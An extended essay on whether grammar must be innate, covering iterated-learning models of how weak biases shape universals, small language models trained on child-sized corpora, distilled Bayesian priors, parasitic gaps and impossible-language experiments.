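They also compare a language to an organism that evolves in partnership with its human hosts. In a commentary listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Roeland Hancock (2008) objects that the metaphor adds no insight to five decades of work on how linguistic and general abilities together produce universals. The objection is reasonable, since we need a model, rather than a metaphor, to work out how strong a bias must be to affect a language.

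### How a weak bias can produce a strong universal

Researchers study the question with models of iterated learning, in which each learner acquires a language from someone who acquired it the same way. In the simplest version, a learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and then produces utterances for the next learner. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who share a prior and follow Bayes' rule. The prior includes the effects of limited memory and of knowledge from outside language, and Griffiths and Kalish warn against reading it as a set of innate grammatical constraints.

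Suppose there are two possible languages, A and B, and every learner starts with a prior of 60% for A. Each utterance points to the teacher's language 90% of the time and to the other language 10% of the time. A learner hears two utterances and adopts whichever language is then more probable.

| What the two utterances point to | Chance if the teacher speaks A | Chance if the teacher speaks B | Language the learner adopts |
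|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 81% | 1% | A |
| One to each | 18% | 18% | A |
| Both to B | 1% | 81% | B |

When the utterances conflict, they cancel out and the prior decides. A child of a B speaker therefore switches to A with a probability of 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19, whereas a child of an A speaker switches to B with a probability of only 0.01. In the long run the number of switches in each direction must balance, which happens when

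share speaking A = 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.01) = 0.95

The proportions are stable when 95% of people speak A and 5% speak B. In each generation, 1% of A speakers' children switch to B and 19% of B speakers' children switch to A, so 0.95% of the population switches in each direction. The shift toward A is fairly quick. If the first teacher speaks B, the chance that a learner speaks A passes one half after four generations and reaches about 85% after ten.

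A preference of only 60 to 40 for A led to 95% of people speaking it. The result would be the same with a prior of 51%, because the prior matters only when the utterances conflict, and then any preference is enough. It would also be the same with a prior of 98%, since two utterances in favour of B would still just outweigh it. A linguist could therefore learn from the languages people speak which one the learners favour, but almost nothing about how strongly, and might mistake a weak preference for a strong one.

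This depends on how learners choose. If they sample, adopting each language with a probability equal to its posterior probability, a learner with conflicting evidence adopts A only 60% of the time. Across all possible pairs of utterances, about 13.3% of the children of B speakers switch to A and about 8.8% of the children of A speakers switch to B. The share speaking A settles at 0.133 ÷ (0.133 + 0.088), or 60%, the same as the prior.

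Griffiths and Kalish proved that samplers reproduce their prior whatever the languages are like and however much data each learner hears, provided that every language can eventually give way to every other. The central step is short. Let P(h) be the prior probability of a language h, and P(d) the probability of some data d averaged over all languages according to the prior. If the teachers' languages already match the prior, learners encounter each set of data with probability P(d) and then choose h with probability P(h | d). Their overall chance of choosing h is

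Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

where the sum covers all possible data. Once a population matches the prior it therefore stays there, and the mathematics of such chains guarantees that it will get there from any starting point.

For learners who choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on how often the data are ambiguous. If learners in the example heard three utterances instead of two, there could be no ties, so the majority would always outweigh a 60% prior, and A and B would each have half the speakers. Real languages are also ambiguous because many utterances fit more than one grammar. In a two-language case that Griffiths and Kalish analyse, speakers of both languages respond to some objects in the same way, and each learner hears only one response. If the languages agree half the time and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, their formula implies that about 95% of speakers will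 use the favoured language, for any prior between 50% and 95%.

### Regularity, irregular verbs and genes

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths applied the same method to something closer to grammar in their conference paper *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Each language in their model expresses four meanings, each by one of four patterns, which gives 256 possible languages. A language is fully regular if all four meanings follow the same pattern. The learners have only a slight bias towards regularity, so a fully regular language starts out about 1.7 times as probable as one in which every meaning follows a different pattern.

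Four of the 256 languages are fully regular, and together they have about 2% of the prior probability. When each learner hears ten utterances and chooses the most probable language, these four end up with 58%. This rises to 70% with six utterances and 84% with three. Less data makes the languages more regular because a regular pattern survives if the learner hears any example of it, while an irregular expression survives only if the learner hears that exact expression.

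This may also explain why some irregular forms last. The ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses, and children hear common verbs often enough to learn each form separately. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent than others, irregular expressions were also concentrated among the frequent meanings. A strong innate bias toward regularity would not by itself predict that pattern.

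Experiments with people show something similar on a small scale. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two studies in which adults learned a miniature language with unpredictable variation and passed it along a chain. It reports that the variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. But weak effects in individuals do not prove that the prior is weak. A sampler with a strong prior may also seem to change the language little if it receives a lot of data, and the language would slowly come to reflect that prior as it passed along a chain.

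So it matters which kind of learner people resemble. Griffiths and Kalish note that people often match probabilities in other tasks, which is evidence for sampling, but that researchers had not explored the question in depth for language. The contrast between the two kinds of learner is sharpest in idealised chains. Learners who hear several speakers and settle on one grammar need not reproduce their prior, even if they sample. Real communities also mix people with different biases, and Smith (2025) describes the consequences as an open question in the encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning*. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, which *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews, the learners with the strongest biases had the most influence on the result.

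If cultural transmission does amplify weak biases, natural selection would do little to favor strong ones. In the example with two languages, people with a 51% prior and people with a 90% prior end up speaking A equally often. Selection acts on how well people communicate, so the stronger bias would give them little advantage. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, conclude that culture can shield the strength of an innate bias from selection, leaving the genes behind it free to drift.

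*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports a later simulation that supports them. In some runs, the starting population had a rigid universal grammar and could learn only a certain type of language. In others, it had no preference. Both populations evolved the same very weak bias towards that type, so the first lost most of its universal grammar, yet almost everyone in both came to speak a language of that type.

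We therefore cannot safely infer that humans have a strong innate constraint requiring a feature just because all languages have it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* goes further and suggests that the strength of a constraint may be unrelated to how widely languages reflect it. This removes one of the traditional reasons for believing in a rich universal grammar, but the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is unaffected because it does not rely on universals.

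### The bias that must already be there

Nativists can reply that amplification requires an initial bias. If the prior in the example were exactly 50% and learners broke ties at random, A and B would stay equally common. Dowman and colleagues found that no type of language came to dominate when their learners had no preference among languages, and concluded that human learners "cannot be 'blank slates'". Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that iterated learning produces only the languages that the prior favours.

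The models also don't show where the bias comes from. A 51% preference for A could be specific to language or apply to learning in general, and the chain would look the same. Griffiths and Kalish say that their results do not decide between nativists and their opponents. A nativist can even welcome the proof about samplers, because it shows how an innate preference could shape the world's languages without prohibiting anything.

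A weak bias is much easier to attribute to a general learner than a strong bias is. Dowman and colleagues' learners are biased only in expecting future events to resemble past ones, which is useful in almost any domain. But we can't assume that every linguistic universal has such a simple source. A general bias could explain why "he" cannot be John in "He said John won" only if it favoured the rule against that reading at least slightly over rival rules. Griffiths and Kalish recommend finding out directly which kinds of language different general learners acquire most easily.

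The size of the bias also matters to the designer of a brain-like AGI, because the AGI would learn languages that have already adapted to human learners over a long time. If its learning algorithm resembled the cortex's closely enough, it would benefit from that adaptation without any built-in grammar. A learner with quite different biases might need more data to learn the same languages.

### What language models add

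Large language models are learners of that different kind, and they bear directly on whether grammar has to be innate. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, an essay about the early versions of ChatGPT, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that these systems have no universal grammar module, yet they acquired human language well enough to stand comparison with people. He recalls heated meetings at MIT in the early 2000s in which followers of Chomsky insisted that statistical approaches to language would never produce anything useful because they lacked universal grammar, a prediction that ChatGPT proved wrong.

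Language models learn grammar without an innate version of it, which refutes the claim that no system could. A transformer's architecture does bias it, making some patterns easier to learn than others. But nobody designed that architecture around the principles of universal grammar, and the same kind of network also learns from images and music.

Nativists can reasonably reply that ChatGPT learned from far more language than a child encounters. Brooks himself puts the difference at a few orders of magnitude and thinks it may keep universal grammar viable. ChatGPT's success is therefore weak evidence about the prior that a child needs. A reader of the essay objected that ChatGPT freerides on grammatical rules that people applied when they wrote its training text. It does, but children also learn from people who already know the rules. The comparison therefore depends mainly on the quantity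 and kind of data, and a fair test would give a general learner no more language than a child hears.

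## Whether a child's input is enough for a general learner

Estimates of how many words children hear by age five run from about 6 million to 60 million. Yang and colleagues compare three such estimates and treat 10 million as a lower bound and 50 million as an upper one. Estimating is difficult partly because it's unclear what to count. Children overhear adults, watch television and listen to stories, and researchers don't agree on how much any of this contributes compared with speech addressed to the child.

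Dupre notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* that developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten trillion is 200,000 times the upper estimate of a child's input. The success of such a model therefore shows only that grammar is learnable in principle, not that a child's input is enough.

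Limiting a model to 50 million words removes the most obvious unfairness in comparing it with a child, but others remain. Dupre, drawing on work by Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, adds that the model must have no other advantage that compensates for the missing data, and that its design must not already favour the right grammar. The second condition is hard to check. Engineers developed transformers to process language, and their attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on any earlier word, is well suited to linking words that are far apart. Children also have advantages, such as seeing what people are talking about. If a model succeeded on text alone, that would therefore be stronger evidence that a child's input is enough for a general learner, while a failure would be weaker evidence that it isn't. Sight can't be essential, though, because blind children also learn language.

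### A test built from the nativists' examples

Yang and colleagues designed a test called PoSH-Bench for models trained at this scale. It covers four rules that nativists often cite and divides them into nine subtypes, each with 500 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks the rule.

| Rule | Subtypes | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 3 | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
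| Islands | 3 | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | 2 | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | 1 | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Islands are phrases that a question word cannot move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". Binding rules determine whom a word like "herself" can refer to. A model gets a pair right if the words of the grammatical sentence are, on average, more predictable to it than those of the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

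The training texts contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. In the three smaller sizes, about three quarters of the text is transcribed speech, including parents talking to children, film subtitles and phone calls. The rest comes from simple stories, books and encyclopedia articles. Each of these sizes has one version with the sentences that directly favour the right rule over its rival, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", and one without them. Yang and colleagues could identify such sentences for only two of the four rules. Their filter, which they deliberately made too broad, caught 0.22% of sentences for question formation and 0.067% for binding.

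The next table gives scores for transformers and, for comparison, a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it and cannot represent phrases.

| Rule | Transformer, 10M words, direct evidence removed | Transformer, 50M words, direct evidence removed | Transformer, 100M words, direct evidence kept | 5-gram model, 50M words, direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 61.4% |
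| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 43.1% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 74.6% |
| Average | 63.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Transformers trained without any of the direct evidence averaged 63.6% after 10 million words and 69.0% after 50 million. Yang and colleagues conclude that these models can learn some grammatical structure from indirect evidence alone, which challenges the claim that such rules can only come from innate syntax.

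The 5-gram scores are a reason for some caution about that conclusion. A model that sees only short strings of words gets about three quarters of the "wanna" pairs right, so a transformer could get many of them right without representing silent copies or anything like them. It might just learn which question words tend to occur with which verbs. The island and binding results are more convincing because the transformer beats the 5-gram model on them by 11 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

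Even these averages hide failures on some types of sentence. After training on 50 million words without direct evidence, transformers scored 91.3% on islands like "after seeing Jack" but 41.6%, below chance, when the question word moved out of a relative clause, as in "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" On binding, they scored 79.9% when the tempting but wrong noun was in another clause, but 50.3% on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the model has to ignore "the girl" because it is only part of the phrase "the girl's dad".

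Transformers made no progress on question formation, the classic example. After training on 100 million words, they scored 51.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A lack of decisive sentences is probably not the main reason. The corpus has 11.6 million sentences, and at a rate of 0.22% the filter would have flagged about 25,000 of them. Many of those may be false alarms, but the idealised child in the earlier example needed only three decisive sentences, despite starting with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the structural rule. Direct evidence did not consistently help elsewhere either. At 50 million words, transformers trained with it averaged 66.9%, slightly less than those trained without it.

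So the results count against both nativists and empiricists. Transformers learned something about islands and binding without the decisive sentences whose rarity in children's input nativists have stressed. But they also failed to use thousands of relevant questions, whereas empiricists expect a general learner to use whatever evidence there is.

### Comparing models with children

Children improve quickly on these rules, according to the older studies that Yang and colleagues collect. In one study, children formed yes/no questions correctly 38% of the time from about age three to four and a half, and 80% of the time from then until nearly six. On binding, scores rose from 57.5% soon after the fourth birthday to 89.4% soon after the sixth. For islands formed by relative clauses, they rose from 55.3% at ages three to four to 92.5% a year later. One study found that children judge "wanna" sentences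 much as adults do by three years and eleven months, but Getz showed that they keep making errors when they speak.

These percentages are not comparable with the models' scores, because the children had to produce a question or act out a sentence with toys, whereas the models only compared two sentences. A child producing a question can go wrong in many ways, such as dropping a word or starting again, so a score of 38% does not mean that the child did worse than a model choosing at random. Children also get distracted and forget the beginnings of long sentences, which lowers their scores even when they know the rule.

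The pace of improvement is a better basis for comparison. Dupre cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so they would hear another 4 to 14 million between the ages of four and six. In that time their performance on binding goes from unreliable to nearly adult. Transformers improved from 65.1% to 73.1% between 50 and 100 million words, even though the larger corpus also included direct evidence. But children's memory and attention also improve over those two years, so we can't attribute all their progress to the extra words.

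### Better models on a child's budget

PoSH-Bench used fairly ordinary networks. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, shows how much better engineers can do when they try to get the most out of a small corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

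Entrants usually report results on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best models from the first three rounds. The top scorer, GPT-BERT, reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time, and a group's pooled judgements agree 96% of the time. By this measure, the best small models are close to a typical adult and do most of their learning within the first 10 million words.

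Entries from 2026 have done little to change this. In the 100-million-word track, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports 78.2% for models that learn how to divide words into pieces, against 74.7% for the organisers' standard model. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score on English BLiMP in the multilingual track was 80.75% in early May.

The 86% score does not prove that a child's input is enough. Most of BLiMP tests common constructions, which nativists and empiricists need not disagree about. Scores are far lower on the rarer constructions in PoSH-Bench. GPT-BERT also fills in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears words in order. Among models that only predict the next word, the best that Bazin and colleagues found reached 75% with 100 million words. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, while a third came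 from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text.

Repetition is a further problem. Since 2025 the rules have limited models to ten passes through the text, where previously there was no limit, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. A child hears most sentences once. The organisers argued that people remember what they have heard and can go on learning from it. That is plausible for a striking remark or a favourite story, but replaying a year of conversation ten times would take an extraordinary memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify their assumption.

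Models trained on little data also tend to generalise in the wrong way. One BabyLM test trains a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". It then checks which rule the model applies to new sentences. In the first round, the large majority of entries followed the superficial rule, though the winning entry trained on 100 million words leaned slightly towards the grammatical one. Yedetore and colleagues found much the same with yes/no questions, where networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children did not adopt the structural rule.

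Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that it is correct. They also think that children and language models must learn differently, because replacing encyclopedia text with speech to children makes no consistent difference to the models. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Tsimane adults in Bolivia rarely speak directly to young children, so it is not clear that children in general depend on such speech either.

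### Adding a bias to the model

If an ordinary network learns poorly from a child's input, it may lack a bias that children have. Yang and colleagues tested three possible biases, each in a small transformer trained on 10 million words of text with no direct evidence for what it had to learn.

One model was trained on strings of nested brackets before it was trained on any English. Each opening bracket needs a matching closing one, so the model practices tracking things that belong together but stand apart, without learning any words or grammar. This training gives the network's initial content a weak bias.

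Another model, a Tree-Planted Transformer, was given much stronger help. A parsing program supplied a tree showing the grammatical structure of each training sentence, and the model learned to direct its attention to words that were close together in the tree. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "dog" and "barked" are far apart in the sentence but close in the tree. No child gets a parser's output, so the model represents a learner who can already work out the structure of sentences.

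The remaining bias imitates a young child's limited memory. A penalty discourages the model from attending to distant words. It shrinks by 40% with each pass through the text and is almost gone after ten passes. The idea comes from the psychologist Elissa Newport, who proposed that a small memory helps children by making them master short phrases first. This bias concerns timing and is not specific to language.

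On BLiMP and other broad tests, the model with trees did best and the one with a fading memory limit came next. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and no bias helped with everything. Trees helped with binding and question formation but not with islands, where the combination of brackets and a memory limit worked better.

The result for trees is some evidence against the nativist view that structure is the missing ingredient. Yang and colleagues gave the model the structure of every sentence, and it still fell well short on the rules that structure should explain. But they tested only one way of implementing each bias, with a small network and fixed settings, and they suggest that children may rely on several biases working together.

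### Distilling a prior into a network

Another approach is to write the desired bias as an explicit prior and then transfer it to a network. McCoy and Griffiths developed a method for this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), which *Nature Communications* published in 2025. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint.

They began with a prior over artificial languages, adapted from a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and the rule combines a few basic operations, such as putting items in sequence, choosing between them or repeating them. In one language, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B, so ACF and ACCCB belong to it. Another repeats the pair AB any number of times, much as English can add one prepositional phrase after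 another in "under the vase on the table in the library". The prior gives higher probability to languages whose rules need fewer operations.

Next, they sampled thousands of languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn. The network starts with random weights. In each round, the program draws a language, copies the network, trains the copy on some strings and tests it on others. It then adjusts the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. If *w* stands for the starting weights and *T<sub>L</sub>*(*w*) for the weights after brief training on language *L*, the procedure looks for the *w* that minimises

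average over languages *L* of error<sub>L</sub>(*T<sub>L</sub>*(*w*))

where the languages come from the prior. The outcome is a set of starting weights from which the network can quickly learn languages that the prior favours. In the last step, the network trains on a small sample of a language it has not met before.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network with distilled weights on 56 artificial languages that they had kept out of the meta-learning. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner to perform as well. The network with distilled weights had the same architecture as the standard one but performed close to the Bayesian learner. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

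This speed made it practical to try the network on 8.5 million words of real speech from parents to children. The gain was tiny. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, fell from 19.75 for the standard network to 19.67 (lower is better). The advantage was larger with less data. With one thirty-second of the corpus, or about 266,000 words, perplexity in a small network fell from 57.4 to 51.2.

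The distilled network did slightly better overall on sentence pairs that test grammar, mostly because it handled repeated structures well, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without such items, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% on one of the test sets. So the prior, which was about repetition, helped with repeated structures but did little for the rest of English grammar.

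### Whether the distilled prior is a universal grammar

A critical comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, likens the distilled prior to a universal grammar. The comparison has some basis, because the theory of formal languages takes its operations from the structure of human language, and the network acquires its bias before any exposure to English, as an infant would have to. If the method made English easy to learn from little data, a nativist could reasonably claim some support from that result, but the comment denies that the simulations show such an effect.

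But on Dupre's definition, an innate trait also has to be dedicated to language. Sequence, choice and repetition are just as useful for describing a tune or the steps in making tea. The prior contains no nouns, verbs or silent copies, and its languages have at most ten symbols, so it seems closer to a general preference for simple patterns. A more direct test would be whether the same starting weights also speed up the learning of music or sequences of actions. McCoy and Griffiths take no side on innateness, and propose that researchers distil rival priors into networks and see which network learns most like a child.

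Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the network has acquired a prior at all. They point out that meta-learning changes only where training starts. From there the network is trained only to fit the data, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout. They found that the network's success depended on stopping training early, after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When they let training continue, the network fitted its examples more closely but got worse at predicting new strings.

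They also object to the way McCoy and Griffiths scored the networks, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score, but it could tell where a string should end only up to 38 As. With 100,000 examples, that limit rose to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any number of As.

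Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, explain the benefit differently. They found that meta-learning from a single well-chosen artificial language could help as much as meta-learning from 5,000. If the network were learning a distribution over languages, one language should not be enough. They think it acquires useful mechanisms instead, such as a counter.

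These criticisms show that the network's inductive bias may differ from the prior the researchers wrote down, which makes the method less useful for testing theories about children. They do not show that the network lacks a bias. If taken as a model of the brain, the method would also face Elman and colleagues' objection to innate content in the cortex. McCoy and Griffiths avoid this objection because they do not claim that people's biases take the form of initial weights.

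### Parasitic gaps

The most direct attempt to use language models as evidence for nativism concerns two rare kinds of question. In "Which book did you return without reading?", "which book" is the object of both "return" and "reading". Question words normally can't come from inside a phrase like "without reading", which linguists call an island, so "Which book did you leave the library without reading?" sounds much worse. Linguists call the gap after "reading" a parasitic gap because it depends on the one after "return". The second kind involves across-the-board movement. "Which film did Ann love and Bob hate?" is fine because the object is missing from both halves, but "Which film did Ann love the book and Bob hate?" is not.

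These are good tests because a crude rule gives the wrong answer. A learner who concludes that nothing can ever move out of an island will reject sentences that English speakers accept.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy argued that networks learn the rules for moving question words, including islands, and so undermine the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this part of grammar. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir reply in *Linguistic Inquiry*, in an article whose abstract appears in Tel Aviv University's *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026). They found that networks trained on roughly as much language as children hear did not come close to the right pattern for parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement. In a related study, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), seven of eight models gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability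 in the vast majority of pairs. This is worse than chance, so these models had learned something that led them to favor the wrong sentence.

Lan and colleagues then added examples of the two constructions to the training text, and one model improved considerably. This suggests that the model could learn the pattern but that ordinary text contained too few examples of it. They take the result as tentative support for the nativist argument.

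One reply is that larger models do learn parasitic gaps. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of them were nearly perfect in English and strong in Norwegian. This makes it hard to argue that learning the pattern requires innate grammar. But GPT-4 was trained on far more text than a child encounters, so the result does not undermine Lan and colleagues' main point.

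A better reply is that the small networks don't represent every learner without a bias specific to language. The argument assumes that if these networks need more examples than children get, children must have something extra that is specific to language. But standard networks learn slowly in general. On McCoy and Griffiths's artificial languages, they needed ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner whose main advantage was a preference for simple rules. A child could be equally far ahead of a transformer without any innate knowledge of islands. To answer this reply, nativists would need to show that even a much more efficient general learner fails on the same input, while empiricists have yet to build one that succeeds.

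### Sufficiency and efficiency

A child's input may contain enough information to learn a rule even if a particular learner can't extract it. The evidence that it does varies from rule to rule. Perfors and colleagues' idealised learner suggests that ordinary speech to children is enough to learn phrase structure in general. Transformers show that even indirect evidence carries some of the information about islands and binding. The decisive sentences for question formation do occur in child-sized corpora, so the information seems to be there, although small transformers fail to use it. Parasitic gaps remain the nativists' best case among those tested this way, since no general learner has yet mastered them from a child's input.

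Children clearly learn language more efficiently than transformers. They reach near-adult performance on several grammatical rules after 50 million words or fewer, while transformers trained on twice as much still perform at chance on one of them. Innate grammar could explain the difference, but so could a better general learning algorithm, several modest biases working together, or the help children get from seeing what people mean. If the explanation is a better algorithm, a brain-like AGI that shared it would not need as much data as a transformer.

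## Whether general learners favour the languages humans have

A general learner that acquired English from a child's input might still not learn the way a child does. If it could just as easily learn languages unlike any that people speak, its biases would differ from ours and could not explain why human languages have the rules they do. Researchers test this by training language models on impossible languages, artificial languages with rules that linguists think no human language has.

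In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They argued that people do not, because universal grammar limits the languages people can learn. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *Mission* (2024) that Chomsky and others who made this claim cited only one experiment for it. In that experiment, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, on unnatural text such as reversed sentences. The networks still learned to match verbs with singular and plural subjects.

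### How to make an impossible language

Kallini and colleagues made their impossible languages by applying a rule to every sentence in an English corpus. The table shows what the main rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". It uses whole words because they are easier to follow, but the experiments moved tokens.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle at random, with a new order for every sentence | messy his bookshelf very He cleans |
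| Shuffle in an order fixed by the sentence's length | very He bookshelf cleans messy his |
| Shuffle within groups of three words | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Reverse the sentence | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
| Mark the verb as singular (S) or plural (P) four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

The counting language in the last row has its own control, in which the marker comes right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

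To compare languages, researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on each one. At intervals during training they measure the model's perplexity on new sentences from that language. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N)

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20, for example, has a perplexity of 20. A language is easier for the model if the model's perplexity on it falls faster or further.

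Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early transformer, five times on each language. Normal English was the easiest to learn and random shuffles were the hardest, followed by shuffles fixed by sentence length. Shuffling within small groups did less harm than within large ones. Reversed English was much closer to normal English in difficulty, and the counting language was almost as easy as its control. The control had a clearer advantage when the researchers measured only how well each model predicted the marker, though the counting models had also learned their rule.

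The proposed explanation is information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. Human languages have this property, and GPT-2 seems to favour it. This fits the ranking fairly well, because shuffling a whole sentence separates related words, whereas reversing it keeps every pair of words the same distance apart. A bias towards nearby words is useful for predicting many kinds of sequence, so GPT-2's preference for English would not require anything like universal grammar.

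### Nine languages instead of one

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and on six altered versions of that text. For two versions, they reversed all or part of each sentence, and for a third they put a marker three tokens after each verb. For the other three, they shuffled the tokens in each sentence in an order fixed by its length, swapped neighbouring tokens, or exchanged only the first and third tokens.

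This gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an altered one. Averaged over training, the real language had the lower perplexity in 28 of them, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder for GPT-2. But in seven of the nine, GPT-2 did no better on the real language than on its full reversal, and the result was the same for exchanging the first and third tokens.

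Ziv and colleagues also asked whether any boundary separated the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. They compared each model's lowest perplexity and the area under its learning curve. Both measures varied far more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

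The comparison between languages is a weak test because perplexity also depends on how a program divides text into tokens. Ziv and colleagues concede that their method may put languages with many word endings at a disadvantage. The 54 paired comparisons avoid that problem, but counting them treats a tiny difference the same as a large one. Exchanging two tokens near the start of a sentence leaves most of it intact, so almost any learner would find the two versions about equally easy.

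Chance may also have affected the smaller differences. The study needed 81 models, one for each altered language and each control. It used about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per model, so each model must have been trained only once. Runs on the same text can end with slightly different perplexities because they start from different random weights, so a single run cannot show whether a small gap would recur.

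Even so, the study shows that Kallini and colleagues' result is fragile. Ziv and colleagues found that the same type of model learned reversed English more easily than normal English. They used different text, a different tokenizer and different training settings, and they admit that such choices could reverse the result. They argue that a measure of human-like bias should not depend on these details. That objection to the method is fair, but it also applies to their own negative result.

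### Complexity as a rival explanation

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, accept that some impossible languages were hard for GPT-2 to learn but deny that this shows a human-like bias. Some of these languages shuffle the words of each sentence at random, which leaves no word order to learn. In others, the shuffle depends only on sentence length, so each length has its own arbitrary order and the model must in effect learn many languages at once. They add that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

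Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible language in it was harder than English. Both sides describe the results correctly, because only the shuffled languages were much harder.

If a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on two languages, any gap between them must come from the learner and could reveal a bias. English meets this condition when compared with its full reversal or with a shuffle fixed by sentence length, because each English sentence turns into exactly one altered sentence with the same length and probability. A random shuffle adds uncertainty about word order that no learner can remove, so even a perfect predictor would have a higher perplexity on it than on English. Bowers and Mitchell are therefore right to dismiss that case.

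But a gap that comes from the learner may reflect a general preference for simple rules rather than a bias towards human language in particular. A language with a different word order for every sentence length takes a long list of instructions to describe, so any learner with that preference will struggle with it. To rule out this explanation, researchers need impossible languages that are about as simple as real ones.

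The counting language comes closer to this, but the linguist Tim Hunter identified a different flaw in it, which Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. In the control, the marker stands next to the verb, while in the counting language it stands four words away. The two languages therefore differ both in whether the rule counts words and in how far the marker is from the verb. The greater distance alone may have made the counting language harder for GPT-2 to learn.

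A fairer control would put the marker at a distance from the verb but place it by phrase, for example after the verb's object. "He clean his very messy bookshelf S" fits both this rule and the counting rule, because the object is four words long. If the words after the verb are instead "his bookshelf on Sunday", the phrase rule gives "He clean his bookshelf S on Sunday", while the counting rule gives "He clean his bookshelf on Sunday S". If a model learned the phrase rule faster, distance alone would not explain the difference.

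Bowers and Mitchell also argue that a model's success on impossible languages is enough to disqualify it as a model of human learning. They give less weight to its failure on some languages, which is expected because mathematical theorems guarantee that a learner that does well on some kinds of data will do badly on others.

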